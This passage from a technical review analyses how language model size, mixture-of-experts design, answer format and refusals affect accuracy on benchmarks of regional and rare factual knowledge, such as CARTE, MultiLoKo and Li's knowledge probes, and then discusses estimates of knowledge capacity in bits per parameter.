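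The selection can make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. On the hard questions, without examples, the Llama models scored 19.4% with 1 billion parameters, 14.9% with 3 billion and 25.1% with 8 billion, although their accuracy on the whole test rose with each increase in size. This is probably because questions that most models fail often have a tempting wrong option. A model with a little knowledge of the subject tends to choose it, while one that picks letters almost at random is not drawn to it. Claire-7B, which was guessing throughout, got 20.6% of the hard questions right, more than several much better models.

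The top score may also be inflated. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 95.2%, but an earlier model from the same family, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the questions. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with its predecessor's wording may have helped. The two models may also share misreadings, in which case Gemini 3.8 Flash could be marked correct for repeating a wrong reference answer. The volunteers rejected or doubted 11% of the questions they checked, and most of the other questions never had a human check.

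Familiarity could explain Gemini's lead of about 9 points over the GLM-5.3 models, but those models were not used to write the questions and still scored about 10 points higher than Luciole-23B. Part of that 10-point lead may come from the scoring, since the online models wrote out their answers and the downloaded ones did not. Still, the comparison suggests that models can learn much more about French regions than those under 30 billion parameters have.

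### Well and poorly documented places

If small models can answer questions about famous places and larger models can also answer questions about obscure ones, the accuracy gap between places should narrow as models grow. CARTE allows a rough check of this. Averaged over the 32 models, accuracy was highest for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and lowest for Centre-Val de Loire, with a gap of about 12 points. The table gives both regions' scores for three model families, with no examples in the prompt.

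| Model | Île-de-France | Centre-Val de Loire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-1B | 45.7% | 47.4% | −1.7 points |
| Luciole-8B | 80.2% | 59.1% | 21.1 points |
| Luciole-23B | 81.2% | 65.0% | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 48.9% | 2.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4% | 49.6% | 15.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 58.4% | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.5% | 62.0% | 10.5 points |
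| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.2% | 66.4% | 10.8 points |

The smallest models score poorly on both regions, so there is hardly any gap between the regions. The gap widens as models grow, then stays roughly constant. Its narrowing from Luciole-8B to Luciole-23B may be due to chance, because Centre-Val de Loire has only 137 questions and the standard error of each difference is nearly 5 points. Centre-Val de Loire also has a relatively large share of questions on regional turns of phrase, which models did badly on, so its low scores may not all come from a shortage of documents.

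*CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about everyday customs in 53 countries and regions. Each question describes a situation where the right behaviour must respect three local norms, such as the acceptance of bargaining in Afghan business meetings. Accuracy rose with model size, but the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest accuracy did not shrink.

The size of that gap depends on the form of the question. When models had to judge four possible behaviours separately as appropriate or not, Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 7.3%, with a gap of 17 points between its best and worst countries. The larger Qwen3.5-27B averaged 50.8%, with a gap of 51 points. The small model's gap was narrower partly because a model that fails almost everywhere has little room for differences between countries. When models wrote their own answers, which the researchers scored from −100 to 100, the gap narrowed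 from 101 points for the small model to 78 for the large one.

The same countries also tend to be difficult for different models. *CultureForest* reports rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.98 between models' country scores in the written form. Developers train their models on much the same public text, and a larger model trained on that text will probably lack the same facts.

The main evidence for places defined by language comes from *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a test in 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each language about paragraphs from popular Wikipedia pages, on topics such as a singer whom few people outside Sweden have heard of. A model's short answer must match one of the reference answers word for word. Average accuracy rose from 26.9% for the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 to 34.3% for the 405-billion-parameter base version, both of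 which are dense. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 28.8 to 39.2 points. In the chat versions of the same models, accuracy rose by 6 points and the gap shrank slightly, from 42.4 to 40.8 points. Having nearly six times as many parameters did not bring the languages much closer together in either case.

Training mattered about as much as size in these results. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7%, 7 points below the similarly sized Llama 3.1 70B. That difference is as large as the gain from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Mixtral 8x22B, an MoE model with 141 billion total parameters, scored 21.6%, between the two dense models. Scores differ too much between developers to show whether the MoE design had any effect.

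*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests models on widely documented regional facts and on knowledge found mainly in local sources. On average, accuracy on the locally documented questions was 14.5 points lower for four leading commercial models and 14.4 points lower for open-weight models. The best commercial model scored 12.4 points higher overall than the best open-weight model, so the stronger models were better at both kinds of question, but the gap between the two kinds was no smaller. The commercial models' sizes are not public, so these results are only indirect evidence about larger models.

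### How multiple choice changes the scale gain

Blind guessing makes scale gains look smaller. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A 10-point rise in the model's knowledge then raises its score by only 7.5 points. With this correction, the gain from Luciole-8B to Luciole-23B would be 6.4 points instead of 4.8.

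Informed guessing has the opposite effect, because a larger model can use general knowledge to rule out options. One of CARTE's hard questions asks which territory annexed in 1768 kept Italian in its notarial records until the mid-nineteenth century. The options are Savoy, the County of Nice, Lorraine and Corsica. A model that knows only that France acquired Corsica in 1768 can answer without knowing anything about Corsica's notarial records. If larger models know more such dates, they will score higher on local questions even without knowing more local facts.

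Small models may also have trouble with the multiple-choice format. Without examples, Luciole-1B chose option B on 55% of the questions, although B was correct on only 21%. Luciole-23B had almost no such bias, so some of its advantage comes from learning to connect an answer with its letter. The base version of Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, chose option A on 59% of the questions and scored 44.1% without examples. After three solved examples, it chose A on 25% and scored 57.6%. That gain of 13.5 points, with no change in the model's parameters, is nearly half of what a tenfold increase in size adds on the CARTE trend.

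Another part of the gain from scale comes from answering more often, because CARTE counts "I don't know" as wrong. Without examples in the prompt, Luciole-8B chose that answer on 11.4% of the questions and Luciole-23B on 3.1%, and the larger model led by 5.5 points. But on the questions each model attempted, the smaller one was right 79% of the time and the larger one 78%. Luciole-8B probably declined the questions it found hardest, so this similar accuracy doesn't make the two models equal. With three examples, both rarely declined, and the larger model's lead fell to 3.7 points.

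*CultureForest* tests models on the same questions with and without a choice of options, and the results can differ greatly. Mistral-7B chose the right option 82.3% of the time. When it had to judge each of the four options separately, it got all four right on 3.5% of the questions, below the 6% expected from random guessing. An analysis of its errors ruled out formatting problems as the cause.

The change of format affects model families differently. Llama 3.3 70B scored 15 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B with multiple choice, but only 4 points higher with separate judgements. Qwen2.5 72B scored 7 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B with multiple choice and 11 points higher with separate judgements. The format can also change the ranking of a dense and an MoE model from the same developer. Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model, scored 3 points lower than the dense Llama 3.3 70B with multiple choice, but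 13 points higher with separate judgements.

Better scores on such questions may not mean more knowledge of customs. *CultureForest* tested whether models recognised each norm as true and its opposite as false. Larger Qwen3.5 models recognised more norms. But accuracy also rose with size on questions where a model had failed to recognise most of the norms involved, so some of the gain came from inferring what would be polite.

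Open questions prevent models from guessing among options, but the answers are harder to score. The chat version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 2.5% on MultiLoKo, compared with 19.7% for the base version. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that chat models often ignored the required answer format, and a correct answer inside a longer sentence may not match the reference. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model judge the answers. The next table shows results from the three tests in points per tenfold increase in parameters.

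| Test | Answer format | Models and parameters | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARTE | Multiple choice | Luciole, 1.3 to 8.1 billion | 44.9% to 70.8% | 33 points |
| CARTE | Multiple choice | Luciole, 8.1 to 23.2 billion | 70.8% to 75.6% | 11 points |
| MultiLoKo | Short answer | Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 26.9% to 34.3% | 10 points |
| Cantonese Wikipedia | Short answer | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 7.8% to 14.6% | 7 points |
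| Bavarian Wikipedia | Short answer | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 15.2% to 24.2% | 10 points |

Only models below about 8 billion parameters show the steep gain, and these models also still have trouble with option letters. Above that size, the gains are between 7 and 11 points in both formats. CARTE's overall figure of 28 points therefore overstates what a developer would gain by enlarging an already large model. The smaller gains still matter, because an increase from 7.8% to 14.6% nearly doubles the number of obscure facts a model gets right.

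### Language skill and local knowledge

Most regional tests use the local language, so a higher score can mean that a model knows more about the place or that it understands the question better. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They asked about each place in the local language and in English, and did the same with general questions that require no local knowledge. From the answers they estimated each model's ability, θ, on a scale where the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between θ and the question's difficulty, *b*:

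P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

They then calculated

knowledge gap = (θ local language − θ English, on local questions) − (θ local language − θ English, on general questions).

For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference between the local language and English was −1.22 on general questions. A model that answers a question correctly half the time in English would then answer it correctly only 23% of the time in the local language. On local questions the difference was −0.27, which would make that figure 43%. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives a knowledge gap of 0.95 in favour of the local language. The gap was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language. Models seem to recall facts about a place more easily in its own language, but their weaker command of that language often hides the advantage.

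On local questions, larger Gemma and Qwen models generally did better in the local language relative to English, although the trend was nearly flat for Qwen3. The knowledge gap rose less regularly with size, and in Qwen3.5 it peaked at around 9 billion parameters. On a test given only in the local language, the improvement in language skill would look like a gain in local knowledge.

The knowledge gap does not measure how many local facts a model knows. If a model learned many more facts and could access them equally well in both languages, its gap would stay the same. The questions are also all multiple choice, but the formula does not correct for lucky guesses, so its estimates may be less reliable for weak models.

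MultiLoKo suggests that the gain from scale can depend on the language of the question. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher on questions in the local language than on their English translations, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 2.7 points higher. The larger model's lead was about half as big in English as in the local languages. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* found the reverse for much smaller Llama models. Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, scores rose from 0.09 to 0.25 on questions in English, but only from 0.09 to 0.15 on questions in the local language. Perhaps the small models were too weak in the local languages to use what they had learned.

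Larger models can gain little in a language they handle poorly. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested how well 14 models with up to 35 billion parameters matched everyday situations with proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen3's score rose from 44.7% to 67.4% in Arabic and from 38% to 89% in Japanese, but only from 29.6% to 30.7% in Amharic, where guessing gives 25%. Gemma 3 27B did best in Amharic, with 41.3%. Because the test measures applying proverbs rather than recalling facts, it shows only that a model needs some command of a language before size can help. Targeted training can provide that command. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model without extra Basque training did worse on local knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter model with it.

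When models already handle a language well, language skill is less likely to explain why larger ones score higher. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that factual knowledge stored in the parameters depended more on model size than linguistic competence did. Large models scored about twice as high as small ones on tests of stored facts, while linguistic competence could stay stable even at moderate sizes.

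Pei and colleagues asked their Cantonese questions in Mandarin, with and without the introduction of the Cantonese article in the prompt. Without the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 14.6%. With it, they scored 69.4% and 85.0%, so the smaller model with the text did far better than the larger one without it. On these questions, size helped more with finding an answer in a Cantonese paragraph than with remembering it, since the larger model led by almost 16 points with the text and by about 7 without it.

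## Accuracy and model size across many models

The regional tests include few models above 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence on whether gains continue beyond that size. Incompressible Knowledge Probes, Li's test of rare facts, covers 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the gain ranges from 2 to 30 points depending on how obscure the questions are. The trend held up in an outside re-analysis, although the way Li chose the questions makes it look more regular than it is.

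### How the test works

Li wanted to estimate the size of commercial models from the facts they can recall, so the questions had to cover facts that a model cannot work out. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the 1,400 questions. About 82% of its suggestions were easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for, because a model can only write questions about facts it can recall. The harder questions therefore came from other sources. The public database Wikidata supplied 557, many of them about universities, museums, bridges, sports clubs and towns. Another 345 require the model to name a computer scientist's research field and one supporting detail, such as a paper or an employer. Li wrote most of the other 97 by hand.

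Li sorts the questions into seven levels using six reference models, which he calls landmarks. From smallest to largest, they are Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each level has 200 questions. A question goes to the level of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and level 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly but a larger one did not, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

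A Google model judges the answers. A correct answer earns one point, naming a researcher's field without a supporting detail earns half a point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. The overall score is the average of the seven level scores. Li's current figures leave out 89 questions, nearly all because of ambiguous names, leaving 1,311.

### The trend across 93 models

The line that best fits the scores is

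accuracy = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(*N*),

where accuracy is in per cent and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. It gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. Doubling a model's size adds 4.8 points.

In Li's test, model size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91), compared with about 41% in CARTE, the French regional test. Much of this difference comes from the range of sizes. The largest model is 25 times the size of the smallest in CARTE and nearly 12,000 times in Li's test. Over such a wide range, differences in training matter less relative to size. The choice of models also contributes, because Li left out some that refused to answer unusually often or had lost ability in later training. In a larger set of 100 open models, which Li used to study change over time, size accounts for 81% of the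 variation.

Individual models can score far above or below the line. Li's 90% prediction interval for a model's size extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy. Command R+ and Command A, two dense models from the Canadian company Cohere, are similar in size, at 104 and 111 billion parameters, but scored 46.6% and 61.2%. That gap is almost as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in size. A comparison of two or three models can therefore easily show the wrong trend, and LocalBench, the test on American counties, included only five models of known size.

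### Total and active parameters

Of the 93 models, 41 are MoE models. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation in their accuracy, while active parameters explain only 41%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) explain in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a re-analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, of Li's first version. Most of the MoE models have between about 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to account for much of the variation in accuracy. Sturb and LawrenceC prefer to compare how well accuracy predicts each parameter count. In the first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. This measure understates the difference, because the narrow range of active counts makes them easier to predict closely.

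The levels of the fitted lines are better evidence than either measure. Li fitted separate lines to the dense and MoE models. The lines put MoE models 2 to 4 points above dense models with the same number of total parameters, and about 20 points above dense models with the same number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and scored 68.8%. The line for dense models gives 67% at 671 billion parameters and 48% at 37 billion.

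Li's results also include three pairs in which a dense and an MoE model come from the same family and have similar total sizes.

| Family | Dense model | Accuracy | MoE model (total, active) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 47.0% | 26 billion, 4 billion | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 46.6% | 30 billion, 3 billion | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 51.8% | 35 billion, 3 billion | 54.8% |

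In every pair, the model with more total parameters is more accurate, by no more than 3 points. If accuracy depended on active parameters, the dense model should lead by 14 to 16 points each time. The parameters that an MoE model does not use on most tokens evidently store facts that the model can usually retrieve.

### Gains at each level of obscurity

The overall gain of 15.9 points is an average across seven levels, and the gain varies widely between them. The table shows the gain at each level and the scores of four models from Meta, none of which Li used to sort the questions. The first three are dense models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The fourth, Llama 4 Maverick, is an MoE model with 402 billion total parameters.

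| Level | Sample question | Gain per tenfold increase | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 points | 87% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 points | 60% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 points | 13% | 51% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 points | 5% | 26% | 57% | 80% |
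| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 points | 0% | 3% | 22% | 51% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 points | 0% | 1% | 5% | 21% |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2.2 points | 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Larger models gain little on the easiest questions because nearly every model already knows the answers. Even Llama 3.2 1B gets 87% of level 1 right. The gain is also small on the hardest questions, because most open models are still too small to know the answers. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama models gain 31 points on level 4 but only 4 on level 6.

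As models grow, accuracy on each level is flat at first, then rises steeply, then levels off near 100%. The steep rise comes at a larger size for more obscure facts. Li attributes this to larger models retaining facts that appear less often in the training text. The Llama scores fit this account. The largest gain is on level 3 from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on level 4 from 8 to 70 billion, and on level 5 from the 70-billion model to Maverick.

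A small gain on level 6 therefore does not show that size has stopped helping. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 46% on that level when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is undisclosed, scored 67%.

Scores on level 7 are harder to interpret, because some very small models do surprisingly well. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 18%, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, although it scored 13% on level 3. It answered the other 82% of level 7 questions incorrectly, so it declined almost none. A model that always answers will sometimes guess the country of a hill correctly. Li also found that nine of the level 7 questions were too easy for that level.

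How much larger models gain on a local test will therefore depend on the mix of questions. A 70-billion-parameter model should score much higher than an 8-billion-parameter one on facts like the founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park. If the facts are as obscure as those on level 6, both models will score close to zero, and size may seem to make no difference.

### Names, dates and places

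Prominence helps models less with dates than with names, and accuracy on founding years did not rise steadily with prominence. Models did best, at 53%, on subjects of middling prominence, which have articles in 6 to 15 Wikipedia language editions. The most prominent group has only 39 questions, however, so its accuracy is less certain.

Li also calculated how much easier or harder each kind of question was than the subject's prominence would predict, averaging over models of all sizes.

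| Question | Number of questions | Accuracy compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year of a journal | 40 | +20 points |
| Founding year of a university | 60 | +12 points |
| Founding year of a museum | 37 | −10 points |
| Founding year of a sports club | 37 | −14 points |
| Opening year of a bridge | 20 | −22 points |
| Founding year of a place | 44 | −31 points |

The founding years of places rank last. According to Li, a town's founding year usually appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while other pages mention the town for its weather, sports teams or trains. Publication details, by contrast, appear in every bibliography that cites a journal. So how often people write about a place is a poor guide to how often they state a particular fact about it.

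Ambiguity may also lower scores. A town can have one year of first settlement and another of incorporation, and a model that gives the year not in the answer key gets no credit. Sturb and LawrenceC found a similar problem with the nursing school of the University of Texas at Austin. The answer key has 1890, when the school opened in Galveston, but courses in Austin began in 1960, and models often gave the later date.

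Models also do worse when names are shared. Among researchers with similar numbers of citations, models recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with distinctive ones. Shared place names may well cause the same problem. One of Li's early questions was when Putnam was founded, but Putnam could be a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida.

### Recall and reasoning over time

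Small models have improved so quickly on many tests that size seems to matter less each year. According to an empirical rule called the Densing Law, the size a model needs for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If this applied to rare facts, models of a given size should gain about 4.5 points in that time, or 1.3 points a month, because doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points.

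Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that accuracy at a fixed size rose by only 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Sturb and LawrenceC got a similar result after adjusting for differences between developers and between model families. Li also collected developers' published scores on four other tests.

| Test | Content | Models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at fixed size |
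|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | Rare facts | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

Models of a given size improve faster on tests that depend more on reasoning, and size explains less of the variation in those scores. SimpleQA results follow the same pattern as results on Li's test, and OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions without using Li's landmarks. SimpleQA is therefore useful independent evidence that factual recall depends on size, although ten models is a very small sample.

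A slow improvement in recall is still possible. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month, just short of statistical significance. That would be 2.4 points a year, about as much as a model would gain from 40% to 50% more parameters.

A recent small model can therefore be much better at reasoning than an older large one and still get fewer rare facts right. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, scored 44.1% on Li's test, while Llama 3 70B, about two years older, scored 57.0%.

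### The influence of the landmark models

Li's sorting rule helps produce the trend that the test measures. A question reaches level 4 only if Qwen3-235B-A22B answered it and Qwen3-32B did not, so the larger model is bound to do better there. The rule for dropping questions also favors larger models. Li drops questions that a smaller model gets right and a larger one gets wrong, because they often have more than one defensible answer. But a smaller model may also know something that a larger one doesn't, and the rule removes these cases too. The test therefore cannot measure how often this happens, which is the subject of Gao and colleagues' claim about smaller models.

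In reply, Li refitted the line 93 times, leaving out a different model each time and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were almost as good as the original fit, with an R² of 0.907. This shows that no single landmark determines the line, but the landmarks still determined which questions are in the test.

A rough calculation suggests that dropping questions did not create the trend. If the dropped questions, 15% of the total, were put back and larger models did no better on them than smaller ones, the overall gain would fall from 15.9 points to about 13.5. The trend could disappear only if larger models did far worse on those questions. The Llama scores also rise in the expected order, although no Llama model was used to sort the questions.

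The rule excludes one comparison that matters for LocalBench. Li's test also covered all five Qwen3 models in LocalBench, with reasoning switched on, and two of them are landmarks.

| Model | Overall | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 55% | 25% | 9% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6% | 72% | 29% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.8% | 76% | 33% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
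| Qwen3-32B (landmark) | 46.6% | 87% | 29% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (landmark) | 54.7% | 89% | 72% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 8.1 points higher than Qwen3-32B overall, and about 6 of those points come from level 4. Under Li's rules, both models should be right on levels 1 to 3 and wrong on levels 5 to 7, so only level 4 should separate them. The actual scores are less extreme, so some verdicts evidently changed between the sorting and the final test. Even so, this lead is not evidence against the tie between the same two models in LocalBench.

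The three Qwen3 models that are not landmarks allow a fairer comparison. From 8 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 21 points on level 3 and by 8 on level 4. It falls slightly on the three hardest levels, where Qwen3-8B also guessed more often than the other two. The overall gain is only 2.6 points. LocalBench may have given a similar result because many of its questions were too obscure for any of these models.

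The six commercial models in LocalBench also have scores on Li's test. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the overall score on Li's test and narrative accuracy in LocalBench is 0.88. Part of this correlation comes from the wide gap between the commercial models and the Qwen3 family, but it is still 0.65 among the commercial models alone. Models that score higher on rare facts in general thus tend to score higher on questions about American counties, so Li's findings on size probably carry over to local facts.

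### What the re-analysis changed

Sturb and LawrenceC examined the first version of Li's paper, which used a different scoring rule. It subtracted a full point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed wildly could score below zero on a level. The paper said negative scores were kept, but Li's code replaced them with zero.

The floor at zero mostly benefited small models, which guess more. Removing it lowered the average score of models under a billion parameters from about 5% to −39%, but that of models over 500 billion only from 57% to 51%. It also reduced R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and steepened the line from about 15 to about 28 points per tenfold increase in size. Size therefore predicted the score less exactly after the correction, but there was still little reason to doubt that larger models do better.

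Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers and 8% of those from Wikidata. One question is which country Cape Simpson is in. The answer key has Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic. They could automatically check only for shared names, so the true number of flawed questions is probably higher.

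Li's estimates of the size of commercial models did not hold up. The corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Sturb and LawrenceC do not trust the new figure either. Li replied under the post that software agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

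In every check, accuracy still rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, total parameters still predicted the accuracy of MoE models better than active parameters did, and models of a given size still showed no clear improvement over time. These three findings are the ones that matter for local facts, because none of them depends on guessing an undisclosed model size.

Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer fall below zero and the floor has no effect. It also removes the 89 questions, but this raised R² only from 0.900 to 0.910. The scoring rule affects the trend much more. With a full-point penalty and no floor, R² on the cleaned questions is 0.83, and with a two-point penalty it is 0.72.

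### Refusals and guesses

Refusals lowered some models' scores considerably. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On level 5, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Li attributes most of the drop to a change in policy on when to answer. Refusals may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor on LocalBench.

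Refusals can make a larger model score lower than a smaller one. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro are MoE models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters. Without reasoning, V4 Flash scored 74.8% and V4 Pro scored 60.1%. On level 5, V4 Pro was right on 34% of the questions and wrong on only 2%, so it must have declined most of the rest. V4 Flash was right on 78% and wrong on 15%. With reasoning, the same V4 Pro model was right on 84% of these questions, so its lower score without reasoning does not show that it knew less than V4 Flash.

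Hermes 3, with 405 billion parameters, is an even more extreme case, scoring 45.6%, hardly more than Llama 3 8B's 43.8%. On level 5, Llama 3 8B answered 12% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, while Hermes 3 answered 7% correctly and almost none incorrectly.

A scoring rule cannot fully solve this problem. Penalising wrong answers lowers the scores of models that guess, and a penalty of a quarter of a point slightly improves the fit, to an R² of 0.94. But the penalty gives a model no credit for questions it could have answered correctly but left unanswered.

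### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built for the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, as it is for anyone relying on the answers. Few of the questions are about places, but some require local facts. An example in the grading instructions asks which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case (Faulkner County).

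The test has two main scores. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

A model that declines every question scores 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of all questions, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the best index, 4.8, because it declined more often.

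Among open models, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the index did not rise consistently. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, scored better on the index than some larger models. In Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking was near the top of the open models in accuracy, but the smaller Llama 3.1 405B beat the Kimi K2 models on the index because it guessed less.

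These results support Li's finding that accuracy rises with model size. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard, but did not sort them using increasingly large models. The rise is therefore not a product of Li's landmarks. The index also shows why two tests of the same models can disagree about size. Larger models recall more facts but are not reliably better at identifying which facts they lack, so a score that combines the two abilities can stay flat as models grow.

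In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The best accuracy has doubled in about a year, even though the questions are now harder. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so it is unclear from this result how much of the improvement came from additional parameters.

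Fable 5.2 leads because it knows so much, even though it still guesses fairly often. The difference between its accuracy and its index implies that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models gave incorrect answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right, the lowest rate in the test. LFM3-1.7B, with just 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

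## How many facts a model can store

Larger models may answer more questions about rare facts simply because they can store more of them. This is hard to test on ordinary models because no one knows how many facts their training text contains or how often each one appears. Researchers have therefore trained small models on facts they invented or counted. In these experiments, the amount a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its size. But even a model with spare capacity can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up a small part of its training text.

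### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and inserted these values into template sentences. Because the values are random, a model cannot infer them from other facts and has to store them.

Picking one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits of information. A university from a list of 300 is therefore worth 8.2 bits, and a birth date from 67,200 possible dates is worth 16. With one more bit for the choice of pronoun, each person comes to

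log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits,

plus a few bits for the name. Partial knowledge counts too. If a model gives the correct university a probability of one quarter, it still lacks 2 of the 8.2 bits, so it gets credit for 6.2. Adding up the bits for all the people and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's knowledge capacity in bits per parameter, provided there are more facts than it can hold.

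Allen-Zhu and Li count each appearance of a fact in training as one exposure, even if the wording changes. After 1,000 exposures per fact, their best models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. This was true of models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, both shallow and deep. When storing the biographies took no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

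At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The capacity figure is extrapolated from models less than a tenth that size, and their estimate of what the textbooks contain is rough.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of sentences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As they added sequences, the amount that a model stored rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only about 9%.

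These figures are higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, probably in part because the tasks differ. Random sequences have no grammar to learn, and the test measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it, without requiring it to connect a name with an attribute. Morris and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the set-up, but in all three studies capacity rose roughly linearly with model size.

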